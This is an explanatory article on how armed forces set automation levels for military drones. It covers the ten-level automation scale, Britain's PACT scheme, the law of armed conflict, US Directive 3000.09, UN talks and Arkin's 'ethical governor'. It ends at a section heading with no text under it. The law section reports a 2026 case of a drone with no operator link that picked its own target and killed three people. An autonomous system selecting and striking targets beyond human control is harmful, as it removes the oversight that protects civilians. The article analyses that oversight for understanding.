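# Setting a military drone's automation level: rules of engagement, trust in target recognition and operator alertness

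## What is being set when a drone's automation level is set?

A military drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. A crew on the ground controls it over a radio or satellite link, and software does part of the crew's work, more in some tasks than in others. The autopilot may hold a course all night without help, while a person still has to watch the video and identify a truck on the road. The level of automation is how much of a given task the machine does without the operator, from none to all.

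Every armed force that flies drones has to choose their automation levels, and the choice involves law, engineering and psychology. Most of the vocabulary is older than the drones and comes from engineers who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s and psychologists who studied pilots and air traffic controllers. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) has a definition of automation that is still useful: a device or system that accomplishes, partially or fully, a function that a human operator used to carry out. Because automation can be partial, a drone can have settings between on and off.

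### One operator, several levels

An operator on a night shift might supervise a single surveillance drone above a stretch of road. The autopilot flies the drone through a series of points she has placed on a map. Software sweeps the camera along the road and draws a box around anything warm. She decides, without help from the software, whether each box holds a cow, a farmer or a man with a rifle. The drone carries no weapon. If it did, it would fire only on a human order.

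So the drone has no single level of automation. In the same minute, the level is high for flying, moderate for searching and zero for identifying what the camera has found. The same is true of aircraft with a pilot on board. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, gives the F-16 fighter as an example. The pilot controls every function except a fully automatic system that detects an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control with the wings level.

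American defence documents tend to use "autonomy" where psychologists use "automation", but they also apply the word to single functions. In the Pentagon briefing *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) used a definition under which autonomy makes "a particular action of a system" automatic, or self-governing within set boundaries.

*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a US Air Force project that built this idea into a test bed, where one station controls several drones and has separate automation levels for four operator tasks: allocation (which drone takes which job), route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. The developers started with the two ends of each scale, because they already had mission-planning software that could run these tasks with no human help and they knew what manual planning required. They then made the levels in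 between by combining features of the two. Even with only four levels per task, there would be 256 combinations, and a single number for the whole aircraft could not distinguish most of them.

### The ten levels

The best-known scale for one such dial comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Later work mostly uses the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The middle column below paraphrases that wording, and the right-hand column applies it to an invented case of a drone with a storm across its route.

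| Level | What the computer does | The drone and the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator reads the weather and draws a new route |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every route the fuel allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one route, which the operator may enter |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The drone turns once the operator presses "accept" |
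| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | The drone turns in thirty seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The drone turns and reports the new route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The drone turns, and the operator can look up why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own program calls for it | The drone turns, and may or may not report it |
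| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator | The drone turns, and the operator has no say |

The steps on the scale differ in kind, so level 8 is not "twice as automated" as level 4. At levels 1 to 4, the operator still has to act, and the levels differ in how many choices the computer offers. At levels 7 to 10, the computer acts regardless, and the difference is mostly in how much the operator hears about it afterwards.

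The step that matters most for weapons is the one from level 5 to level 6. Level 5 is management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator stops it within a set time. If the operator doesn't respond because they are asleep, distracted or unsure, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. The length of the veto window also matters a great deal, but the scale doesn't account for it, so a window of five seconds and one of five minutes both count as level 6.

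*Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, compared consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. About 78% recalled being surprised by automation. These are opinions about flying airliners, so they are weak evidence on how well anyone would perform with a drone. But they show why weapons are an awkward case, since an urgent decision to fire combines the time pressure and workload that moved these pilots towards exception with the high stakes that kept them at consent.

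### Four stages inside a task

A single scale has another weakness, which Sheridan himself helped to repair. "Finding a vehicle on the road" is one task to a commander, but it contains several kinds of work, and a machine may be good at some of them and poor at others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages, each with a level of its own:

- **Acquiring information:** pointing the camera, collecting the images, filtering out noise.
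- **Analysing it:** picking a warm shape out of the background and estimating what it might be.
- **Deciding:** choosing between following the vehicle, ignoring it and calling someone.
- **Acting:** turning the aircraft, moving the camera or, on an armed drone, releasing a weapon.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant this as a method for designers. The designer proposes a level for each stage, then asks how it would affect the human's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills that fade without practice. If these effects are acceptable, the designer then considers further questions, such as how reliable the machine is and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. One lasting recommendation is that the machine can have a high level for acquiring and analysing information, but should have a lower one for deciding and acting where the risks are high.

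The stages also help to distinguish two easily confused terms. Aided target recognition is software that marks likely targets in sensor data for a human to judge. It automates much of the first two stages but none of the later ones. Automatic target recognition is software that classifies targets without a human judging each one. Neither term implies that a weapon will be used, and neither amounts to identification, which means establishing that a particular object or person is a lawful target. Software may correctly label a pickup truck without establishing whether it is a lawful target.

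In practice the border between aided and automatic recognition is a matter of small details on a screen. In the experiment behind *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), participants each supervised four simulated surveillance drones that photographed soldiers. Every photograph needed a label: friendly, enemy or not a target. Forty-one people made it into the analysis, and each of them flew one mission under each of four conditions:

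- **Manual:** the drones found the soldiers, and the participant chose every label.
- **Advice:** a message suggested a label ("Stryker thinks this is an ENEMY"), and the participant still had to select one.
- **Consent:** the suggested label was already selected, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drones' label stood unless the participant overrode it.

Even the "manual" condition included automatic detection, so "manual" described only the later stages. The advice and consent conditions differed only in whether the menu came up blank or already filled in. A person who clicks "confirm" on a filled-in menu forty times may be judging forty soldiers, or may have stopped judging after the tenth, and the software has no way of detecting which. The veto condition doesn't require anyone to judge, so it counts as automatic, with a human able to interrupt.

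### The British scale, and the idea of a contract

Ten levels are a lot to keep in mind in a cockpit, so British researchers cut them to six for fast-jet pilots in a scheme called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks). *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 NATO symposium paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes its origins. Since the late 1980s, researchers had wanted a "safety net" that would take over the aircraft if the pilot blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way was up. Pilots accepted the idea guardedly, but a machine that could override them "proved hard to sell". PACT was a way to let the machine step in without taking away the pilot's authority.

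| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Everything | 1 |
| 1, At Call | Advises, but only on request | Keeps full authority | 2 to 4, on request |
| 2, Advisory | Advises unprompted | Accepts the advice or not | 2 to 4 |
| 3, In Support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action | 5 |
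| 4, Direct Support | Advises, then acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke | 6 |
| 5, Automatic | Does the whole task | Can interrupt | 7 to 9 |

The matches in the last column are approximate. At Call depends on who starts the conversation, which the ten-level scale leaves out, and PACT has no equivalent of level 10, because the pilot can interrupt even at Automatic. Taylor and colleagues took the names from army terms for how one unit supports another, so that military users would already know roughly what to expect. A pilot has only three modes to remember (commanded, assisted and automatic), because the four middle levels all count as "assisted".

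The contract is more original than the scale. Before the flight, the pilot assigns each task a default level and lists the other levels to which the machine may move it during the mission, with the conditions for each move. The paper's example is the release of chaff, the clouds of metallic strips that confuse an enemy's radar. Its default is 5, because a missile leaves little time to consult the pilot. In some circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The contract can therefore set a maximum level and also rule out particular levels below it.

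The contracts differ from task to task, so one event can move several tasks to different levels. If a pilot knows he is disoriented and is trying to cope, the scheme that Taylor and colleagues propose moves recovery of the aircraft's attitude from level 2 to 3, ground-collision avoidance from 3 to 4 and mission replanning from 1 to 2. The British team demonstrated the underlying system at Farnborough in March 2001, in a simulated mission against a surprise threat. This work was for pilots in a cockpit, but the paper extends the argument to drones, whose pilots are remote from the aircraft and have, if anything, more trouble keeping track of what is going on.

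### Who sets the level, and when

Up to four parties help set a drone's automation level. The designer decides which levels exist, often years before any mission. If the software offers only manual and automatic, nobody in the field can choose consent for a task. The commander then sets the highest level allowed for one task in a given situation. The operator chooses a level within that limit, either while planning the mission or during it. The machine can also change the level if someone has given it rules for doing so.

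PACT allows most of this. A task's level can come from the pilot's standing preferences, a choice made during pre-flight planning, a change made in the air (by touch screen, voice or buttons on the stick and throttle), or an automatic rule the pilot has agreed to. Researchers call automation adaptable when the operator changes the level and adaptive when the machine does. There is a long debate over which works better in flight.

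The U.S. Air Force paper would mostly leave it to the airman to decide when to hand over a function, based on how much the machine deserves trust, whether anyone can verify what it is doing, how risky the operation is and how badly the mission needs the help. The machine would take over by itself only in limited cases, such as when there is very little time or lives are about to be lost. This division is sensible, but it assumes the operator has attention to spare for choosing automation levels. An overloaded operator has little, which is a good reason to settle as much as possible before take-off.

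### What the choice depends on

The first consideration is law and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when, where, how and on whose authority force may be used. These restrict the use of weapons far more than flying or searching, and they generally set the maximum level of automation allowed. The U.S. Air Force paper, for instance, treats human decision-making over the use of force as a fundamental requirement, whatever the software can do.

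Another factor is how far anyone can trust target recognition. The software can produce a false alarm, reporting a target where there is none, or a miss, failing to report one that is there. A force wants its operators to have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on the software as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. Good average reliability is not enough for this, because the same software may do well over open desert and badly over a town. According to the U.S. Air Force paper, people lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly.

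The third consideration, and the easiest to forget when writing a specification, is the operator's alertness. Psychologists use the term "arousal" for bodily and mental activation, which ranges from drowsy to highly stressed, and people tend to work badly at both extremes. They are also subject to the vigilance decrement, which means that the longer they watch for a rare event, the more likely they are to miss it. According to the U.S. Air Force paper, this decline can begin after as little as thirty minutes, while a drone operator's shift lasts hours. Raising the level of automation can remove the work that was keeping the operator alert, so the law and the software may allow a level that the operator cannot properly supervise.

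### The case against level scales

Some people doubt that the scales are worth having. The best-known criticism came from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense. In a slide presentation, the board told the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It complained that designers often overlooked how human and machine would work together. The board still wanted the armed forces to use autonomy more aggressively, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reported.

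An automation level specifies who decides and who acts, but not what the human and the machine have to know about each other. Of two drones at level 6, one might show the operator the image, the reason for the proposed action, the machine's confidence and a countdown, while the other flashes a line of text. Only the first gives the operator a fair chance of catching a mistake. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a related objection by Johnson and colleagues (2011), that choosing a level gives a designer no guidance on how to build it into an interface. The machine can also often do more without the human losing anything, although the scales suggest otherwise. Software that steadies a shaking camera picture, for example, takes nothing from the operator and lets her see more.

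The Board proposed replacing levels with a three-part framework. ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) lists the parts as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and human-machine system trade spaces. This means a designer should consider how wide the span of control is (one aircraft or a whole operation), how the division of work changes during the mission, and the benefits and drawbacks of each way of dividing it.

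Those are good questions, but three years later the U.S. Air Force paper was still using levels, function by function. There is some reason to keep them, because the level measurably affects the operator. Intermediate levels keep the operator more active and more aware of the situation than full automation does. Help with gathering information or carrying out actions harms that awareness less than help with generating options and choosing between them, particularly when the machine is imperfect. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites an experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002) that also favored a middle level, with the largest gains when the machine asked for consent. A scale can also include some of what the critics find missing. PACT's table has a column for what the system must tell the pilot at each level, from advice before the action to a warning if it fails.

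The scales also survive because an order needs a limit that a commander can enforce. A commander can enforce "consent for every weapon release" but not "work well with the machine". The Board's objection is strongest against a single number for a whole aircraft, and against any number given without further detail. If an order reads only "imagery analysis, level 6", the crew still needs to know how many seconds the veto window lasts, what the screen will show in that time, and what the drone will do if the link drops before anyone answers.

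## How do the law and rules of engagement limit the level?

"Consent for every weapon release" is an example of a ceiling, the highest level of automation allowed for one task in a given situation. Ceilings come from the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement for the operation, national weapons policy, and the safety authorities that clear the aircraft to fly. The people who write these rules don't use the ten levels of automation, so an armed force has to translate the rules into levels, one task at a time.

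### Three duties in an attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, which governments added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Britain and Canada have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, although it accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding custom.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The protocol defines civilians only by exclusion, as anyone outside the listed categories of fighters, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected, so a lawful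 target can become a protected person within minutes, even if he still has his rifle.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm and advantage are both forecasts, and they have no common unit. Suppose an ammunition truck is parked beside a market. A drone's camera can show how many people are at the stalls, but the military advantage of destroying the truck depends on whether its ammunition is for an assault the next morning or for a depot that is already full. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not in itself a violation.

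Precaution is a duty to take care throughout the planning and conduct of an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and give a warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty bears most directly on automation, because somebody must still be watching and able to stop the weapon. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link to its operators exploded beside an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, after its software had chosen a target near the front, most likely some propane tanks. The operators could not have called it off, whatever they learned after the launch.

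Artillery is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell either. The important difference is that more can change between the last human decision and the impact of a drone, because a drone may search for an hour while a shell is in the air for about a minute.

The protocol sets standards for the attack but does not require a person to press a button or specify how people and software divide the work. The highest level of automation it implicitly allows therefore depends on the surroundings. Software that picks out warships might satisfy all three duties on an empty sea but none of them in a crowded harbour.

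### What rules of engagement add

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but not looser. They combine legal duties with policy, such as keeping away from a border or reassuring an ally. Most are secret, although their general form is well known.

Rules of engagement usually allow force on two grounds. The first is status, which applies when a senior authority has declared a force hostile. A crew may then attack members of that force once it has identified them. The second is conduct, which applies when someone has committed a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force against those the crew is protecting, or has shown hostile intent, meaning a threat to use force imminently. The difference matters a great deal for automation. A declared enemy's tank alone in a desert is about as easy a case as a machine will get. Intent is much harder to judge, because a man digging beside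 a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and the two look much the same from above for the first few minutes.

The rules also set how certain an identification must be. American rules for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. The definition gives no percentage, and requiring a recognition score of 0.9 or above would not express the same standard. A score of 0.93 for "truck" applies only to the label, not to whether the truck is a legitimate target, and how far anyone can trust the score is a separate question about the software.

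The rules also determine who can approve a strike. A commander close to the fighting may be able to approve one on an isolated vehicle, while a strike likely to harm civilians may have to go to a general or a minister. Permission usually applies only within a certain area and until a certain time. These limits are the easiest part of the rules to automate, because a machine can continuously compare a position with a boundary.

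Some rules directly cap the automation level. *Unmanned Military Vehicles* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), which summarises a NATO research group's work on human control of these vehicles, gives the example of a rule that allows force only if the human operator authorises it. This rule limits weapon release to level 5 or below on the ten-level scale.

### The permissions a strike needs, in order

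Armed forces differ in the details, but a deliberate drone strike generally has to pass through something like the following sequence.

| Permission or check | What someone must settle | Human judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Area and time | Is the aircraft where, and when, its orders allow force? | Little; software can check it |
| 2. Identification | Is this person or object a lawful target, to the certainty the rules require? | Yes |
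| 3. Authority to use force | Does the approving commander agree that force is justified here? | Yes |
| 4. Estimate of civilian harm | Who and what else would the weapon affect? | In part; software can calculate the area, but a person must judge whether the picture of who is inside it is good enough |
| 5. Proportionality and precautions | Is the harm excessive, and would another weapon or another hour reduce it? | Yes |
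| 6. Authority to release the weapon | Does the commander still approve, knowing the estimate and the plan? | Yes |
| 7. Final check | Has anything changed? | Yes, to go ahead; software may stop the strike |

The approvals at steps 3 and 6 are easy to confuse. The commander approves using force against the target at step 3, then approves a specific strike and the harm expected from it at step 6. Each approval protects people only if the commander weighs the case before giving it.

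The last row shows that the ceiling on automation can differ for starting a strike and for stopping one. Wrongly halting a strike loses the force an opportunity, which may be serious when its own troops are under fire, but wrongly starting one may kill people whom the law protects. There is therefore a good case for letting software refuse a strike at a high level of automation, even where it may only propose one.

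### Canada's Authority Pathway

Canadian government researchers have built this sequence into a screen. Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency, set up a simulated control station to prepare for the purchase of a long-endurance drone. It had positions for a pilot, a sensor operator, two imagery analysts and two electronic warfare analysts. In a preliminary trial with a six-person crew, several members often lost track of the situation and did not consider the rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict while engaging targets. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness to unfamiliarity with the system. One crew in an unfamiliar simulator is thin evidence about real operations, but the finding is still a concern because a limit on automation based on human judgement depends on the human having the rules in mind.

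The participants suggested that an automated aid might help, which led to the Authority Pathway. A strip on every crew member's display shows the steps of an engagement, with completed steps in green and outstanding ones in orange. The crew fills in a checklist for identification. The crew commander confirms it and sends an electronic request to the tasking authority, the person with the power to approve force. The tasking authority can grant the request, or refuse it and flag the items that were missing or inadequate. The crew and the tasking authority repeat this process before weapon release. If the mission changes from watching a village to supporting troops under fire, the checklist changes to match the rules that now apply.

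The designers broke the ten steps of an engagement into nineteen sequences of decisions and assigned automation levels from PACT, the British six-level scheme. The operator decides whether neutral or friendly people are near the target, with the software giving warnings at level 2. When the software proposes what to do next, it works at level 3 and needs the operator's authorisation. The designers thought weapon release should probably remain with a human for the foreseeable future.

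They also listed the drawbacks. Too many alerts can overwhelm a crew. People who get used to a cue may hesitate to report something without it. Those who rely on the checklist may not know what to do when it fails or when they join a coalition that doesn't use it. In the most urgent cases, a radio call may be quicker.

Four nations later tried a more developed version in a large international exercise, as part of a system that let one operator control unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, at sea and under water. This version had an interlock that prevented the weapon's release until every step was complete. Military participants placed it among the top three strengths of the whole system and rated it the most trustworthy of the new technologies, saying that it took a lot of stress away from the operator. These opinions don't show whether crews with the interface broke fewer rules than crews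 without it, which is the main question after the first trial. A crew can also complete the checklist but answer a question such as "civilians present?" incorrectly.

### Safety clearance and the lost link

A drone also needs clearance to fly, whether or not it carries a weapon. Its operators need permission to use the airspace, which often means a block kept clear of other traffic, because nobody is on board to watch for other aircraft. An airworthiness authority also has to accept that the aircraft, ground station and software are safe together. Changing the flight software may mean the authority has to review that approval, so a commander in the field usually can't add a new automation level for flying.

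The harder part of the clearance is planning for the loss of the data link. The drone must already have instructions to hold its course, climb, go to a known point, return to base or, as a last resort, come down where it is least likely to hurt anyone. While the link is down, the flying task is effectively at level 10 because the operator cannot intervene. Safety rules therefore require a minimum level of automation for flying, even though the law and the rules of engagement limit the automation of weapons.

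A lost link can also raise the effective level of automation from 6 to 10. Under management by exception, the drone uses the weapon unless the operator vetoes it before a countdown ends, and the operator can't do that without a link. This doesn't happen under management by consent, because the weapon stays unused until the operator approves. An order that allows management by exception for a weapon should therefore state that the permission ends if the link is lost.

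Draper and colleagues wanted a drone to continue its mission within the rules of engagement when sunspots or jamming degraded communications, but their example rule allowed force only on the operator's authority. This combination still seems right. Under that rule, a drone that loses its link to the operator can keep flying and filming but cannot fire. An enemy with a jammer can therefore prevent the strike, which accounts for much of the pressure to allow a higher level of automation.

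### What the American directive requires

The most detailed public policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a November 2012 version on 25 January 2023. It covers armed drones but exempts unarmed drones, mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Class in the directive | Who selects the target | Nearest of the ten levels |
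|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects an individual target or a specific group, and the weapon engages only that | Up to 5 |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages, and an operator can intervene before damage becomes unacceptable | 6, or 7 if the operator can still halt the engagement |
| Other autonomous | The weapon selects and engages after activation, with no further operator action | 7 to 10 |

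The levels roughly match the directive's classes. The directive treats the operator-supervised class as one kind of autonomous weapon, so its main dividing line is between consent and exception, although it uses neither term.

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a column on the screen and the missile then homes in on one of its vehicles, but autonomous if she sends it to look for any tank of that model. A semi-autonomous weapon can still be highly automated. It may find, track and identify potential targets, rank them and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which to engage.

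The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a human must approve each shot or that the United States bans autonomous weapons, although people often read it that way. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and in a paper for the UN talks in 2018 the US government explained that the word was deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every situation. On this view, a commander may exercise judgement by choosing where, when and against what to activate a weapon.

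The directive's procedural requirements are firmer. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

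At the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans, including how the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check that the weapon, its screens and its training have been shown to allow proper judgement. They also need a completed legal review, evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and a plan for monitoring it in use. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

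Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by materiel such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against materiel;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

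Under the third exemption, a drone could carry a system that shoots down an incoming missile unless the operator intervenes. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that uses lethal force against people. Such a weapon isn't forbidden, but it needs the senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need.

The 2023 directive is less explicit than the 2012 version about lost communications. The 2012 version said that if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised human had not already selected. The current directive has no separate rule for this. It requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". It also lists "communications degradation" among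 the causes of failure whose probability and consequences designers must minimise. The old prohibition partly survives by implication, because a drone that began choosing targets when its link dropped would no longer meet the definition of semi-autonomous. An explicit rule was better because a programmer could test against it.

The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon also changed "a human operator", the 2012 wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, to "an operator". This change is smaller than it looks because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

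Programmes may not always follow such policies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The ten projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't prove a breach of Directive 3000.09, but it is a reason to ask for the monitoring plan before relying on it.

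### A revision with a deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the directive will also have an annual review for the first time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping fielded systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. Small Wars Journal (2026) says commanders at every level remain personally accountable under the memorandum.

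Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked what would offset the risk if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his list of the safeguards at stake, including geographic limits on use, the ability to terminate an engagement, and resistance to enemy manipulation.

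Other critics want to change the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* argues that people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, and that the update should tighten them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This would address a weakness in the directive, which doesn't cover an unarmed drone that finds targets for another aircraft if the drone is considered alone, even when its software has largely chosen the target by the time an operator approves the strike.

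The 90 days ended in early September. In October, Hindustan Times still gave the 2023 definition as American policy and mentioned only the order to update it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished a new version, so the January 2023 text is the one to use for now, though anyone relying on it should first check whether it has been replaced.

### Britain's looser wording

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published by the Ministry of Defence in June 2022, is the fullest public statement of British policy. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits before it operates. The ministry opposes weapons that lack such involvement throughout their life cycle. In November 2024 it followed the policy with JSP 936, an internal directive on how defence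 projects should make their AI dependable.

In practice this is close to the American position, with "context-appropriate" in place of "appropriate". But the American Directive 3000.09 has classes of weapon, named officials and a list of exemptions, so a designer can find out which rules apply to a project. The British policy has no equivalent classes. A House of Lords committee urged the government in December 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does require Britain to review the legality of every new weapon. But the national policy is too general to set a limit on automation for a particular task, so a British commander who wants one will have to find it in the rules of engagement.

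### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a decision. International forums also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026).

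The members made some progress in September 2026, when they agreed on a non-binding text, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the convention's review conference met to decide what to do with it. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries favoured legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

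*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that an expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Existing law applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime, and the talks have not yet changed anything for a force setting levels in 2026 or 2027. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

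### Can anyone write the rules into software?

The dispute in Geneva is partly about power and military advantage, and partly about the older question of whether engineers could program a machine to follow the law.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case that software could keep an armed robot within the law and the rules of engagement in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He proposed an "ethical governor", a piece of software between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The governor holds prohibitions drawn from the law and the rules of engagement. It keeps the weapon locked if an action would break any of them, or if no order authorises force. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great. In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds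 enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the site is protected.

Arkin bases his argument on how people behave in war. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't act out of revenge and needn't shoot first to save itself. Arkin claimed that robots might eventually do better than soldiers in some narrow settings, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

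In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), the lawyer Michael Schmitt argued that a weapon that can't recognise civilians is still lawful in a place where there are none, so the law gives no ground for condemning autonomous weapons as a category. Armed forces already use software to estimate civilian harm when they assess proportionality. Schmitt accepted that a machine could not weigh military advantage, but he argued that people could set cautious limits in advance for each type of target and revise them during the operation.

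Critics make two objections, which advances in technology affect differently. The first is that machines lack the ability. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, pointed out that no one can program a test for "civilian" when the law defines the word only by exclusion. Draper and colleagues held that computers could not judge consequences as a human does, and warned of "brittleness", the tendency of preset rules to fail in circumstances their designers didn't foresee. These were fair descriptions of the software of their time, but an argument from what machines can't do needs checking again with each generation of machines.

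The other objection would apply even to a very capable machine. The duties in an attack belong to people, and the Red Cross argues that someone who uses an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. It is hard to see how that person can weigh the harm of an attack without those details. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the same concern as a problem of predicting and limiting a weapon's effects. The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that proportionality is an act of interpretation for which someone must answer, so even a program's correct output would not be the judgement the law requires.

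Schmitt argues that the commander judges the attack as a whole at the moment of launch, much as an artillery officer does. This works well if the area is small, the time short and the targets distinctive, but badly for a drone that may search a district all afternoon. The Red Cross has in effect accepted this approach for the first kind of case. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limiting the rest to military objects, limited areas and periods, and places without civilians. Schmitt's easiest lawful cases could mostly meet these conditions. The targeting of people remains in dispute, as does whether a limit that someone set in the morning still holds in the afternoon.

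Arkin compares the robot with an unaided soldier, but a force could instead require both a human decision and the governor's approval for each strike. This would add the machine's steadiness without letting it start an attack. The interlock in the Authority Pathway is a modest version of this idea. Arkin could fairly respond that the arrangement fails when the communications link fails or when an attack comes too fast for a person to follow. That response strongly supports automatic defence against missiles, where the targets are objects, but it is a weak argument for automating a planned strike on a person, where waiting is usually possible.

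With present knowledge, most drone strikes are better controlled by using a software governor as a second check on human decisions. The governor can check areas, hours, protected sites and missing approvals, while people with time to consider them judge hostile intent and proportionality. But the software checks also depend on the labels the governor receives. In Arkin's cemetery simulation, the software was largely given the identity of the fighters and the site. If a recognition program labels a tractor as a tank, a governor that applies every rule correctly may still allow the missile launch.

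## When can target recognition software identify a target?

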